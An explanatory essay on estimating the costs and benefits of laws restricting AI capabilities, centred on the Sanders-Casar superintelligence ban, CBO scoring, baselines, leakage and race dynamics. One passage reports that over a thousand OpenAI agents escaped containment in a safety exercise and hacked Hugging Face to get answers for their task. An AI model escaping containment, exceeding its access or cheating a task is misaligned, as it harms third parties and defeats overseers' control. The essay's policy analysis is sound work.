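# Estimating the costs and benefits of restricting an AI capability before it is deployed

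## What is being estimated, and who makes the estimate

A capability restriction is a law that bans, delays or limits the development, release or sale of AI systems that can do some specified thing. Governments usually weigh a proposed law partly by its expected costs and benefits. For most products, they can start from sales, users and accident records, but an AI capability that nobody has yet used at scale has none of these. Anyone estimating the effects of restricting such a capability must do so before the law takes effect (economists call this an "ex ante" estimate) and before the capability has a market.

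A sweeping example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip people of control. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti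 (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

In an analysis of this bill, "costs" and "benefits" refer to the effects of the restriction, not of AI. Losing the good that the restricted systems would have done is a cost of the bill, and preventing the harm they would have done is a benefit.

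Some of the costs are ordinary. A Cabinet department needs staff and buildings. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, and preparing those plans takes work. The value of the systems that nobody would build is harder to estimate. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Losing any breakthrough that depended on a paused system would be a cost with no market price.

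That column may also include products already on sale. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, pointed out that the sponsors' own press release attributes that ability to today's models. If this reading is right, part of the bill restricts products that already have customers and revenue, and the analyst has data for that part.

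The benefit of the bill is the harm it would avoid. Sanders spoke of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, raised the possibility of AI-designed bioweapons that might kill tens of millions of people. These examples describe the size of the harm, but an analyst also needs to know how likely it is without the bill and how much less likely it would be with it. The sponsors' material includes neither figure. The reduction would be smaller if the work moved abroad, which economists call leakage. The bill would have the United States seek international agreements for that reason.

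### The forms a restriction can take

The Act combines several kinds of restriction, and the cost of each depends on a different unknown. A permanent ban removes all future benefits of the banned systems, so its estimated cost depends heavily on how far ahead the analyst looks. A moratorium only postpones the benefits, so its cost depends on how long it lasts, which the text often leaves open. The Act's pause would end when a department that does not yet exist is ready. Sanders had introduced another bill in the U.S. Congress earlier, in March 2026, to stop construction of new data centers (*S. 4214*, 2026). The clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* has no end date, so construction resumes when Congress passes another law that expressly allows it. Before estimating the effects of either pause on AI, an analyst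 has to forecast when the department will be ready or when Congress will pass that law.

People who agree about the risks can still disagree about whether a restriction should be a permanent ban or a temporary pause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for a federal AI agency, opposed a permanent ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) but thought a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary.

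A capability threshold restricts any system that can do a listed thing, such as helping to design a biological weapon. It requires a test for that capability, and small changes in its wording can greatly change which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, but according to press accounts, the introduced bill covers only systems that exceed it. The 10^25 threshold is instead based on the amount of computing, a stand-in for capability that is easier to measure.

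Under staged release, a developer may build a system but must pass checks before more people can use it. The approval requirement in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) works this way. The Act would also have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI, and a program like that could supply the checks. The costs are testing and months of delay for each model.

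Other bills limit who may have access. The CHATBOT Act, listed in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, would require family accounts for chatbot users under 13 and verifiable parental consent for those aged 13 to 17. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) concerns exports to "covered high-risk actors". Unlike a complete ban, limits of this kind leave some people with access, and their use gives the analyst further evidence about the capability.

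### Budget scores and regulatory impact analyses

Governments make two quite different official estimates, and newspapers tend to call both of them "the cost".

A budget score is a budget office's estimate of what a bill does to government spending and revenue. A regulatory impact analysis is a regulator's account of what a rule and its alternatives do to everyone: firms, users, bystanders and the government itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban needs a $200 million agency, lowers tax receipts by $300 million, deprives users and producers of $5 billion in value and prevents $8 billion in harm. The budget score is a $500 million increase in the deficit. The impact analysis has a net benefit in the billions. (It would not add the lost tax on top of the lost value, since the tax is a share of value that the analyst has already counted.)

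A budget score can leave out much of what an AI bill would cost. The American Action Forum's entry for the CHATBOT Act reads "No direct appropriations", although the Federal Trade Commission would have to enforce the law and chatbot companies would have to build the account systems. By contrast, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments hold off on heavy regulation and spend freely on expertise, information and legal authority so that they can regulate well later. By its account, taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost, so nearly all of it would appear in a budget score. Someone who compared only the budget scores of that program and a ban could easily conclude that the ban was cheaper.

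| | Effects on the treasury | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congressional Budget Office, with the Joint Committee on Taxation for tax bills | The agency writing the rule, with review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) |
| European Union | European Commission, in a financial statement attached to its proposal | European Commission, in an impact assessment that its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews |
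| United Kingdom | The Treasury and the sponsoring department; the Office for Budget Responsibility checks the costing of Budget measures | The sponsoring department, in an impact assessment; the independent Regulatory Policy Committee has reviewed the larger ones |

The timing of the assessment also differs. The Commission normally assesses a major law before the European Parliament and the member states vote on it, but amendments they add later often go without an assessment. British departments likewise prepare assessments for government bills. In the United States, the analysis of social costs and benefits comes later, when agencies write regulations, and nobody has to prepare a cost-benefit analysis of a bill. The Congressional Budget Office must estimate the budgetary effects of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it adds a short statement on mandates, the duties and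 prohibitions that a bill imposes on states or private parties.

Congress could therefore pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act without any official estimate of the benefits given up or the harm avoided. An impact analysis would come only when the new department started to write rules, after the ban and the pause had become law.

### The American rules in 2026

Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, still governs regulatory analysis in the executive branch. Under the order, an agency should adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs, which is a looser test than showing that the benefits are numerically greater. The agency sends significant rules to OIRA before publishing them. "Economically significant" rules require the fullest analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules that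 affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or that have a material adverse effect on areas such as a sector of the economy, jobs, or public health and safety. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but it has since returned to $100 million. A rule that restricted frontier AI would almost certainly be economically significant.

The method is in Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget on how to choose a baseline, value effects and treat uncertainty. The office issued it in 2003 and rewrote it in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump directed the office in Executive Order 14192 to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Economists still disagree about the revision. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, defended updating the text, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted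 to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

Executive Order 14192 also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. Because the offset counts only costs, an AI restriction with large net benefits would still need savings elsewhere unless it was exempt, for example on national security grounds. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* notes that the government's published agenda still labels each rule by its status under the order. Another order, issued in February 2025, extended OIRA review to independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, which would likely enforce several AI bills.

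An agency's analysis may still leave most costs unquantified, even for a program with decades of records. When the Department of Homeland Security rewrote its rule on immigrants likely to depend on public benefits in July 2026, it quantified little beyond the cost of reading the new rule, according to the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation*, and discussed the other costs in words.

### The basic terms

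To illustrate all of them, suppose a legislature is considering a ban on AI systems that adjust patients' drug doses without a doctor's approval, and nobody sells such a system yet.

The *baseline* is what would happen without the restriction. If a million patients would have been using the system by 2028, the analyst measures the ban against a million users, not today's zero users.

*Compliance cost* is what regulated parties spend to obey a rule. If the legislature required safety testing instead of imposing a ban, and ten makers each spent $2 million a year on testing, the compliance cost would be $20 million a year.

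*Forgone benefit* is the value that users and producers lose from the restriction. If each of the million patients would have valued the system at $300 a year and paid $200 for it, each loses $100 a year. If supplying the system would have cost the maker $150 per patient, the maker loses another $50 on each. The forgone benefit is therefore $150 million a year, not the $200 million in lost sales.

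*Discounting* converts future sums to their present value. A benefit of $100 million ten years away is worth about $74 million today at 3% a year and $51 million at 7%, the two standard rates in the 2003 Circular A-4. At 2%, the main rate in the 2023 version, it is worth $82 million. The choice of rate matters far more over long periods. If the same benefit is fifty years away, it is worth about $23 million at 3%, $3 million at 7% and $37 million at 2%.

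The *value of a statistical life* is the amount people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, they pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. If the dosing system would have killed twelve patients a year, the ban's benefit is $120 million a year. If the system would also have saved patients by catching doctors' mistakes, each of those lives counts as a $10 million cost of the ban.

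The estimate for the Act depends mostly on how much the Act would reduce the probability of a disaster. At $10 million each, ten million deaths come to $100 trillion. If the bill removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster, the benefit would be $100 billion; at one in 100,000, it would be $1 billion. No plausible refinement of the compliance costs would change the estimate by that much. When nobody can defend a probability, an analyst may use break-even analysis to work out how likely the harm would have to be for the restriction to be worth its cost.

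### What evidence exists before deployment

Before a capability is deployed, the analyst has no prices from which to infer what users would pay, no record of how fast it spreads or what people do with it, and no incidents from which to calculate a rate of harm. Winter and Bullock add that even the people who build an AI system may at first be unaware of some of its capabilities.

A good deal of evidence about a capability may exist before it is deployed. Developers and outside evaluators test models in the laboratory, often before release. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason reported the estimate because it bears on whether current models already "greatly accelerate"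 AI research, the phrase used in the bill.

Incidents can happen even before deployment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. This is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often one would happen in commercial use, because one event in an exercise doesn't show how many runs went without a failure.

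Trials with earlier models can help estimate both the costs and the benefits of a restriction. Researchers give a model to one group of people and not to another, then compare how well the groups do a task, which may be useful work or a step towards a weapon. The result applies to the model tested, so extending it to a stronger successor is a forecast, and the analyst should present it as one. Sales of earlier models also give a rough idea of what customers might pay for the next one.

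The remaining evidence comes from comparable technologies, and the estimate depends heavily on which one the analyst picks. Winter and Bullock use nuclear power as a warning against early regulation, suggesting that the barriers to it have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. A few paragraphs later, they use nuclear weapons to argue that a truly transformative technology with military uses will need some regulation. Both comparisons are reasonable, but using only one would determine much of the estimate before the analyst calculated anything.

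## Defining the restriction and what would happen without it

The ban on automatic dosing systems in the earlier example costs $150 million a year in forgone benefits. It prevents twelve deaths a year, a benefit valued at $120 million, so it leaves society $30 million a year worse off. Those figures apply if, without the ban, makers would sell the system as planned to a million patients. If competition would instead have pushed them to release it early, with twice as many fatal errors, the ban would prevent $240 million a year in harm and leave society $90 million a year better off. If insurers would have made hospitals keep a doctor in charge anyway, the ban changes nothing, so its costs and benefits are both zero.

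The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the restriction, since nobody has deployed the capability yet. It determines whether the restriction makes any difference at all, and later choices, such as the value of a statistical life, only rescale that difference. The analyst has to know exactly what the restriction does before forecasting the baseline.

### What the restriction changes

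Rules with the same purpose can restrict different things. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, includes several ways for the US government to slow the most advanced AI development. Under one of them, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Existing products would stay on sale, so the loss would come from later or weaker future models. A ban on public release would instead keep the product from customers while letting the developer continue to build and use it internally. To assess the first rule, the analyst needs a forecast of how companies would divide their computing power. To assess the ban, the analyst needs a forecast of release dates.

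Another of the group's proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Its effect depends almost entirely on how much AI would otherwise accelerate that research. The rule's benefits and drawbacks are both small if the acceleration is small, and both large if AI is about to speed up its own development dramatically. The AI Futures Project suggests that sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept the rule because they would expect its drawbacks to be small.

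The next choice is whom the restriction covers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable AI models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency focuses on effects on US citizens and residents and reports effects abroad separately, so the main total could leave out much of the loss from a shutdown like this.

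A restriction's legal duration can differ from the delay it causes. If a statute imposes a ten-year pause but foreign developers reach the same capability after one year, the pause keeps the capability out of the world for only one year. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States acting alone could achieve a delay of a year or so at most, while an international agreement might achieve one of years or even decades.

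Whether a restriction destroys value or postpones it makes an enormous difference to the total. At a 3% discount rate, losing $150 million a year forever costs $5 billion today. Losing it for two years costs about $290 million. (A delay can also slow later growth, which makes it more expensive than this.)

A pause postpones harm as well. If the dosing system returns unchanged after two years, the pause has prevented only the deaths in those years, valued at about $230 million. If the makers use the two years to halve the error rate, the pause also prevents $60 million in harm every year afterwards, worth about $1.9 billion today. But the analyst should credit the pause with that improvement only if the makers would not have made it anyway. They might have found the errors faster by using the system on real patients, though the errors would have harmed some of them.

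The baseline also includes what developers would have done voluntarily. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the means to slow automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many people in the industry want restraint, but only weak evidence that their employers would show any without a law. The AI Futures Project thinks voluntary limits are possible but fragile, because one company's defection could set everyone racing again. Companies also hold models back for commercial reasons or offer them only to selected customers. If a company would have waited six months before releasing a model anyway, a law requiring a twelve-month wait adds six months of delay, and the costs and benefits of the first six months belong in the baseline.

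### Leakage

Some of the restricted activity may leak abroad or to other suppliers. Suppose half the dosing patients get an equally good foreign system at the same price. The ban now prevents six deaths instead of twelve, so its benefit falls from $120 million to $60 million. Patients lose $50 million instead of $100 million, but the domestic makers still lose their entire $50 million in profits, so the cost falls only from $150 million to $100 million. The ban's net loss grows from $30 million to $40 million. In a national appraisal, leakage tends to reduce the benefits of a restriction faster than its costs, because the profits go abroad.

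Leakage includes only the customers, researchers and investment that move to foreign laboratories because of the restriction. Work that those laboratories would have done anyway belongs in the baseline. For example, if a Chinese company was already going to build a model, the baseline includes that model and the harm it would do to people who were always going to use it.

Leakage depends first on how good the alternatives are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Forecasts of such gaps go out of date quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months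 behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Similar benchmark scores do not prove similar ability to attack computer systems, but an analyst who had assumed a year's lead would have had reason to revise that assumption.

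These gaps also arose while American companies kept advancing and others learned from them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two main ways of catching up. Laboratories can copy a rival's methods. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Laboratories can also train on the outputs of a rival's model, usually called distillation, which may reduce the computing power they need several-fold. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by CNAS (2026), described "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distill American models.

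The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. That estimate depends on how much copying matters. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation (training on another model's outputs) contributed at most a little to Moonshot's model, whose strength came from good work on data, algorithms and training. If Chinese companies in general depend as little on copying, the catch-up time is closer to four to eight months. An appraisal of a unilateral halt should consider both catch-up times.

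Leakage also depends on what the law restricts. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Controls on physical goods leak too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Published model weights are the hardest to restrict, since their developer no longer controls them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work on published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

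The supply of open models may shrink even without any Western law. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If so, a baseline that assumes today's four-month lag will last indefinitely would overstate leakage to people who need to run a model privately, although customers might still buy access from a Chinese company.

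### How long a capability stays out of reach

Even without a rival government or a change in policy, a restriction can weaken as the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), offers a framework that begins when someone demonstrates a capability at the frontier. Every other actor pursues the capability if it is worth more to them than it would cost to acquire. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge then reduce that cost, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. As the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the government will tolerate, enforcement takes more work, and may eventually take more than the government can sustain.

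A small calculation gives the timing. Let C be the cost of reproducing the capability today, V the most an actor would pay for it, and f the factor by which the cost falls each year. The actor can afford it after t years, where

t = log(C ÷ V) ÷ log(f).

We set C at $500 million, since *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts individual training programs for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The factor f has two parts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by Anson Ho, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives a training cost that falls about 15-fold a year, with a range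 from 3 to 75. The table shows how long each actor has to wait without a restriction.

| The most the actor would pay | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 15-fold a year | Cost falls 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (a mid-sized company) | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| $1 million (a rich criminal group) | 5.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| $10,000 (an individual) | 9.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.5 years |

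Now suppose that export controls and rules on renting computing power make the capability ten times as expensive for anyone without permission. At the middle rate, the criminal group waits 3.1 years instead of 2.3, so the restriction accounts for about ten months of delay, not the full 3.1 years. It delays the company and the individual by the same ten months, because falling prices take equally long to cancel out a tenfold increase for everyone. Making the capability a hundred times as expensive would only double the delay.

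Slowing the fall in cost, by contrast, delays an actor longer the further the cost has to fall before that actor can afford the capability. If limits on research reduced the yearly decline from a factor of 15 to a factor of 8, the criminal group would wait about eight months longer and the individual more than a year longer.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the error bars on published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, is near the upper end of Ho's range. There are also reasons to expect a slower fall for small actors. Some of the measured progress comes from methods that save more computing power the more of it a developer uses, so a criminal group training on a small cluster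 would gain less from them. The final training run is also only part of the expense. Ho notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final runs.

A better-known figure from Epoch AI is similar to the middle rate, but it measures the cost of using a trained model and does not show what it would cost to train one from scratch. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the "price of thought" has fallen 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The rate of decline also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

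The price of using a model does matter to an actor who can get hold of one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. An individual who would have to wait four years to afford to train a model with the capability might therefore be able to download one after only a year. The baseline date for each class of actor is the earliest date on which they could train such a model, download it, buy access to it or steal it, so a restriction that blocks only the slowest of these routes doesn't delay them.

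Sytsma concludes that governments should use the time gained from a restriction to add safeguards at the later steps between a capability and the harm. For a biological weapon, those steps would include obtaining laboratory materials, which may remain scarce after the models have become common. An appraisal should list that work separately, because a delay with a funded plan for better defenses has a larger benefit than the same delay without one.

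### What rivals would do

People who oppose a national moratorium often argue that it would cede the technology to China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

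Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, quote that argument and reply with a game-theoretic model in which states may each gain from a moratorium. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and the loser gets less, depending on how much of the advantage goes to the winner. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states, and this harm, C, can be greater than the value of winning. The size of one state's lead and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also affect the outcome.

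A simplified version that omits most of their equations shows why C matters so much. Suppose two equal states compete and the winner gets everything. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then certain to finish first, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15 × C. Breaking the pause is therefore the better choice only if C is below about 2.3. If a government thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good, it does better by keeping to the pause, as long as the other side does too. If the loser would still receive half the benefits, the threshold drops to about 0.7.

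The full model leads to one of four situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

This shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, but it does not predict that China or the United States will pause. The 15% is an assumption loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe and leaves out how each state would check on the other. In the model, the case for racing is also strongest when the two sides are nearly level, and a lead of a few months is close to level. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though they expect it to grow as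 governments take the risk more seriously.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Any cost of carrying out that threat would be part of the cost of the moratorium.

The two claims about rivals are compatible, because a unilateral limit can move activity abroad while a joint one benefits both countries. For a bill like the Sanders-Casar Act, which imposes limits at home and seeks agreements abroad, the analyst should estimate the effects with no foreign response and with a matching one, then say how likely each response is. Averaging the two cases into a single leakage rate would hide the assumption that most affects the result.

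### What waiting does to the baseline

Forgoing a restriction now may not leave the same choice available later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. His plan for a future halt would limit the computing power used in training and gather the necessary chips in monitored data centers. He identifies 15 developments that could make such a halt harder or impossible. He classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

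Better algorithms can weaken a compute threshold like the one in the Sanders-Casar Act. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take 10^24 next year, and a developer could build it without reaching the threshold. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to monitor many more clusters, including smaller ones. Enforcement is even harder once a dangerous model exists. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted.

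Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he concludes that governments should act early. To quantify the cost of waiting, an analyst also needs at least a rough estimate of how likely governments are to lose the ability to restrict the capability in a given year. Barnett's argument supports preparation more than an immediate ban. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitoring and pursuing diplomacy, which he expects to cost relatively little. If a government could take those steps, one baseline for evaluating a ban should assume that it does. Under that baseline, the analyst should attribute the value of keeping the later choice open (option value) to those steps and credit the ban only with what it adds.

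### Signs of a bad baseline

An appraisal is inconsistent if it treats the same harm as inevitable in one part and preventable in another. An opponent of a ban may argue that it would prevent nothing, because China will have the capability in seven months, and then count decades of lost medical progress against the ban. If good Chinese systems are coming that soon and Americans can use them, much of that progress will happen anyway. A supporter can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the ban is urgent because laboratories around the world are about to reach the capability, then crediting a national law with preventing the harm from all of them.

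Some baselines assume that the number of users will stay at zero, or that training costs or the gap between countries will stay at today's level, even though all of these are changing quickly. Others measure costs and benefits over different periods, for instance by weighing the costs of a two-year pause against a catastrophe that the pause would only postpone.

If developers would have tested their models voluntarily, neither the cost of that testing nor the benefit of preventing accidents through it is due to the law. An appraisal that excludes only one of them measures costs and benefits against different baselines.

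Combining figures from different sources can have the same effect. To illustrate one of its proposals, the AI Futures Project assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed and around 40% under the proposed rules, a reduction of 35 percentage points. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk from racing. An analyst who applied the 35-point reduction to the 15% baseline would credit the restriction with removing more than twice the risk that existed.

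## Producing the budget score

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is usually the first official body to estimate what a bill in the US Congress would cost. For a prohibition, it estimates what federal agencies would spend on enforcement, what the government would collect in fines, and what the ban would cost the people and companies that have to obey it. That last estimate goes into the mandate statement, the only part of an ordinary score that can include the value of a banned product.

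### From staff numbers to the mandate statement

CBO first estimates how many people the agency would need to write and enforce the rules, then multiplies that number by the average cost of an employee, which was $240,000 a year in its 2026 estimates. If the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill had 1,000 employees, it would spend about $240 million a year on staff. Congress would normally have to provide that money in a separate appropriations act, so CBO lists it as "spending subject to appropriation" and leaves it out of the bill's effect on the deficit.

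Fines count as revenue and reduce the deficit, so a ban scores better if companies often break it than if they obey it. CBO's *S. 836, Children and Teens’ Online Privacy Protection Act* (2026) estimates the budget effects of a bill that would, among other things, stop websites and apps from collecting personal information from anyone under 17 for direct advertising. Penalties under the existing children's privacy law had averaged $50 million a year. The bill would nearly double the number of young people covered, and CBO expected another $164 million in penalties over ten years. CBO therefore scored the bill as reducing the deficit by $164 million, although enforcement and studies would cost $16 million in the first five years.

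The mandate statement comes from the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed so that members would know before voting what duties a bill imposes on others. The law defines the cost of a mandate as what people or companies would have to spend to comply. Obeying a ban may require no spending, so if a bill bans the production or sale of a good, CBO also counts the net income lost because of the ban. CBO included income from lost sales in its estimate for the Synthetic Drug Control Act of 2011, which would have banned certain chemicals. In May 2026, CBO (2026) applied the same idea to H.R. 8283, a bill prohibiting some transactions with sanctioned parties, and described the cost as "any income or profit lost".

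Net income can be much smaller than the forgone benefit. In the earlier example, the ban on automatic dosing systems costs $150 million a year, but CBO would count only the makers' $50 million in profits, because the ban imposes no duty on the patients. A company that is still losing money on a product might have no net income to forgo, even if it has many customers. The mandate statement also leaves out effects on employment, inflation and the size of the economy.

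CBO then compares the total with a threshold, which for private-sector mandates is $214 million a year in 2026. If the cost would exceed the threshold in any of the first five years in which the mandate applies, CBO must publish an estimate of the amount where it can. If the cost would stay below the threshold, CBO can say so without giving a number, and may only describe the cost with a word such as "small". Exceeding the threshold does not block a bill that restricts private companies, because Congress's rule against considering expensive unfunded mandates protects only state, local and tribal governments.

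### The human cloning ban of 2001

The House Judiciary Committee's report *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001) contains the clearest example of a budget score for restricting a technology that hardly anyone was using, along with a long dissent. The bill that CBO scored would have banned cloning human embryos for any purpose, including research, and importing any product derived from them. Offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison, and anyone who had profited would have faced a civil penalty of at least $1 million.

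CBO finished its estimate three days after the committee approved the bill. After consulting the Department of Justice, it expected few prosecutions and therefore a negligible effect on revenue and spending. It classified the ban as a mandate on both public and private bodies. But government and industry sources had indicated that "limited, if any" human cloning was under way, so CBO concluded that the ban would impose "minimal costs", well below the private-sector threshold, which was then $113 million.

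Ten committee members signed the dissent. They argued that the bill would block some of the most promising research in medicine. Stem cells from a cloned embryo would carry the patient's own DNA, so the patient's immune system would be less likely to reject a transplant. The dissenters hoped that stem cells might one day repair damaged hearts, and noted that 4.8 million Americans had congestive heart failure. The majority replied that adult stem cells were already helping patients and that cloned embryos were therefore unnecessary.

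The two sides disagreed about the forgone benefits. Patients would lose little if adult stem cells could serve the same purpose, but they might lose an enormous amount otherwise. The dissenters thought a medical revolution might come within five years, but neither side estimated how likely the therapies were to succeed. CBO had no reason to estimate this, because in 2001 no one was yet earning the income that companies might someday make from selling a therapy.

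The import ban increased the possible loss, because patients could not have turned to foreign suppliers. The dissenters pointed out that under the bill Americans could not have imported a cure for cancer if British researchers had derived it from a cloned embryo.

They also saw that banning the research would prevent it from producing results that could persuade a later Congress that the ban had been a mistake. The committee nevertheless rejected an amendment that would have ended the ban after five years. A permanent ban on developing an AI capability would also prevent the research needed to judge the ban, unless other countries continue the work and publish what they find.

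### The Chip Security Act

A bill can receive a low score even when the market it affects is large. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) concerns advanced AI chips, which companies already sell in large numbers. Under the bill, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would tighten existing export controls by requiring exporters to add security mechanisms to the supply chain, such as location trackers, on-site audits or legal attestations.

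CBO estimated a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031 for ten more employees at the bureau, who would finish the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. It expected very few additional people or companies to incur penalties, so the penalties would change the deficit by less than $500,000.

CBO also expected the bureau to deny more export licenses. A denial can cost an exporter a sale, and CBO usually counts income lost to a prohibition as a mandate cost. It did not do so here because exporters of advanced AI chips already need a license, and current law contains no presumption that the bureau will grant one. Since companies are not entitled to a license, making the conditions for getting one stricter does not impose a cost on them under the mandates law. CBO applied the same reasoning to the requirements for security mechanisms.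 The only private-sector mandate it found was a requirement to provide information on request, which applied to companies in the chip business that do not need a license. CBO expected them to have that information readily available, so the cost fell below the threshold.

The $12 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of ten employees, but it provides almost no information about the cost to chipmakers. The score would be the same whether fitting trackers and losing sales cost them a little or a lot.

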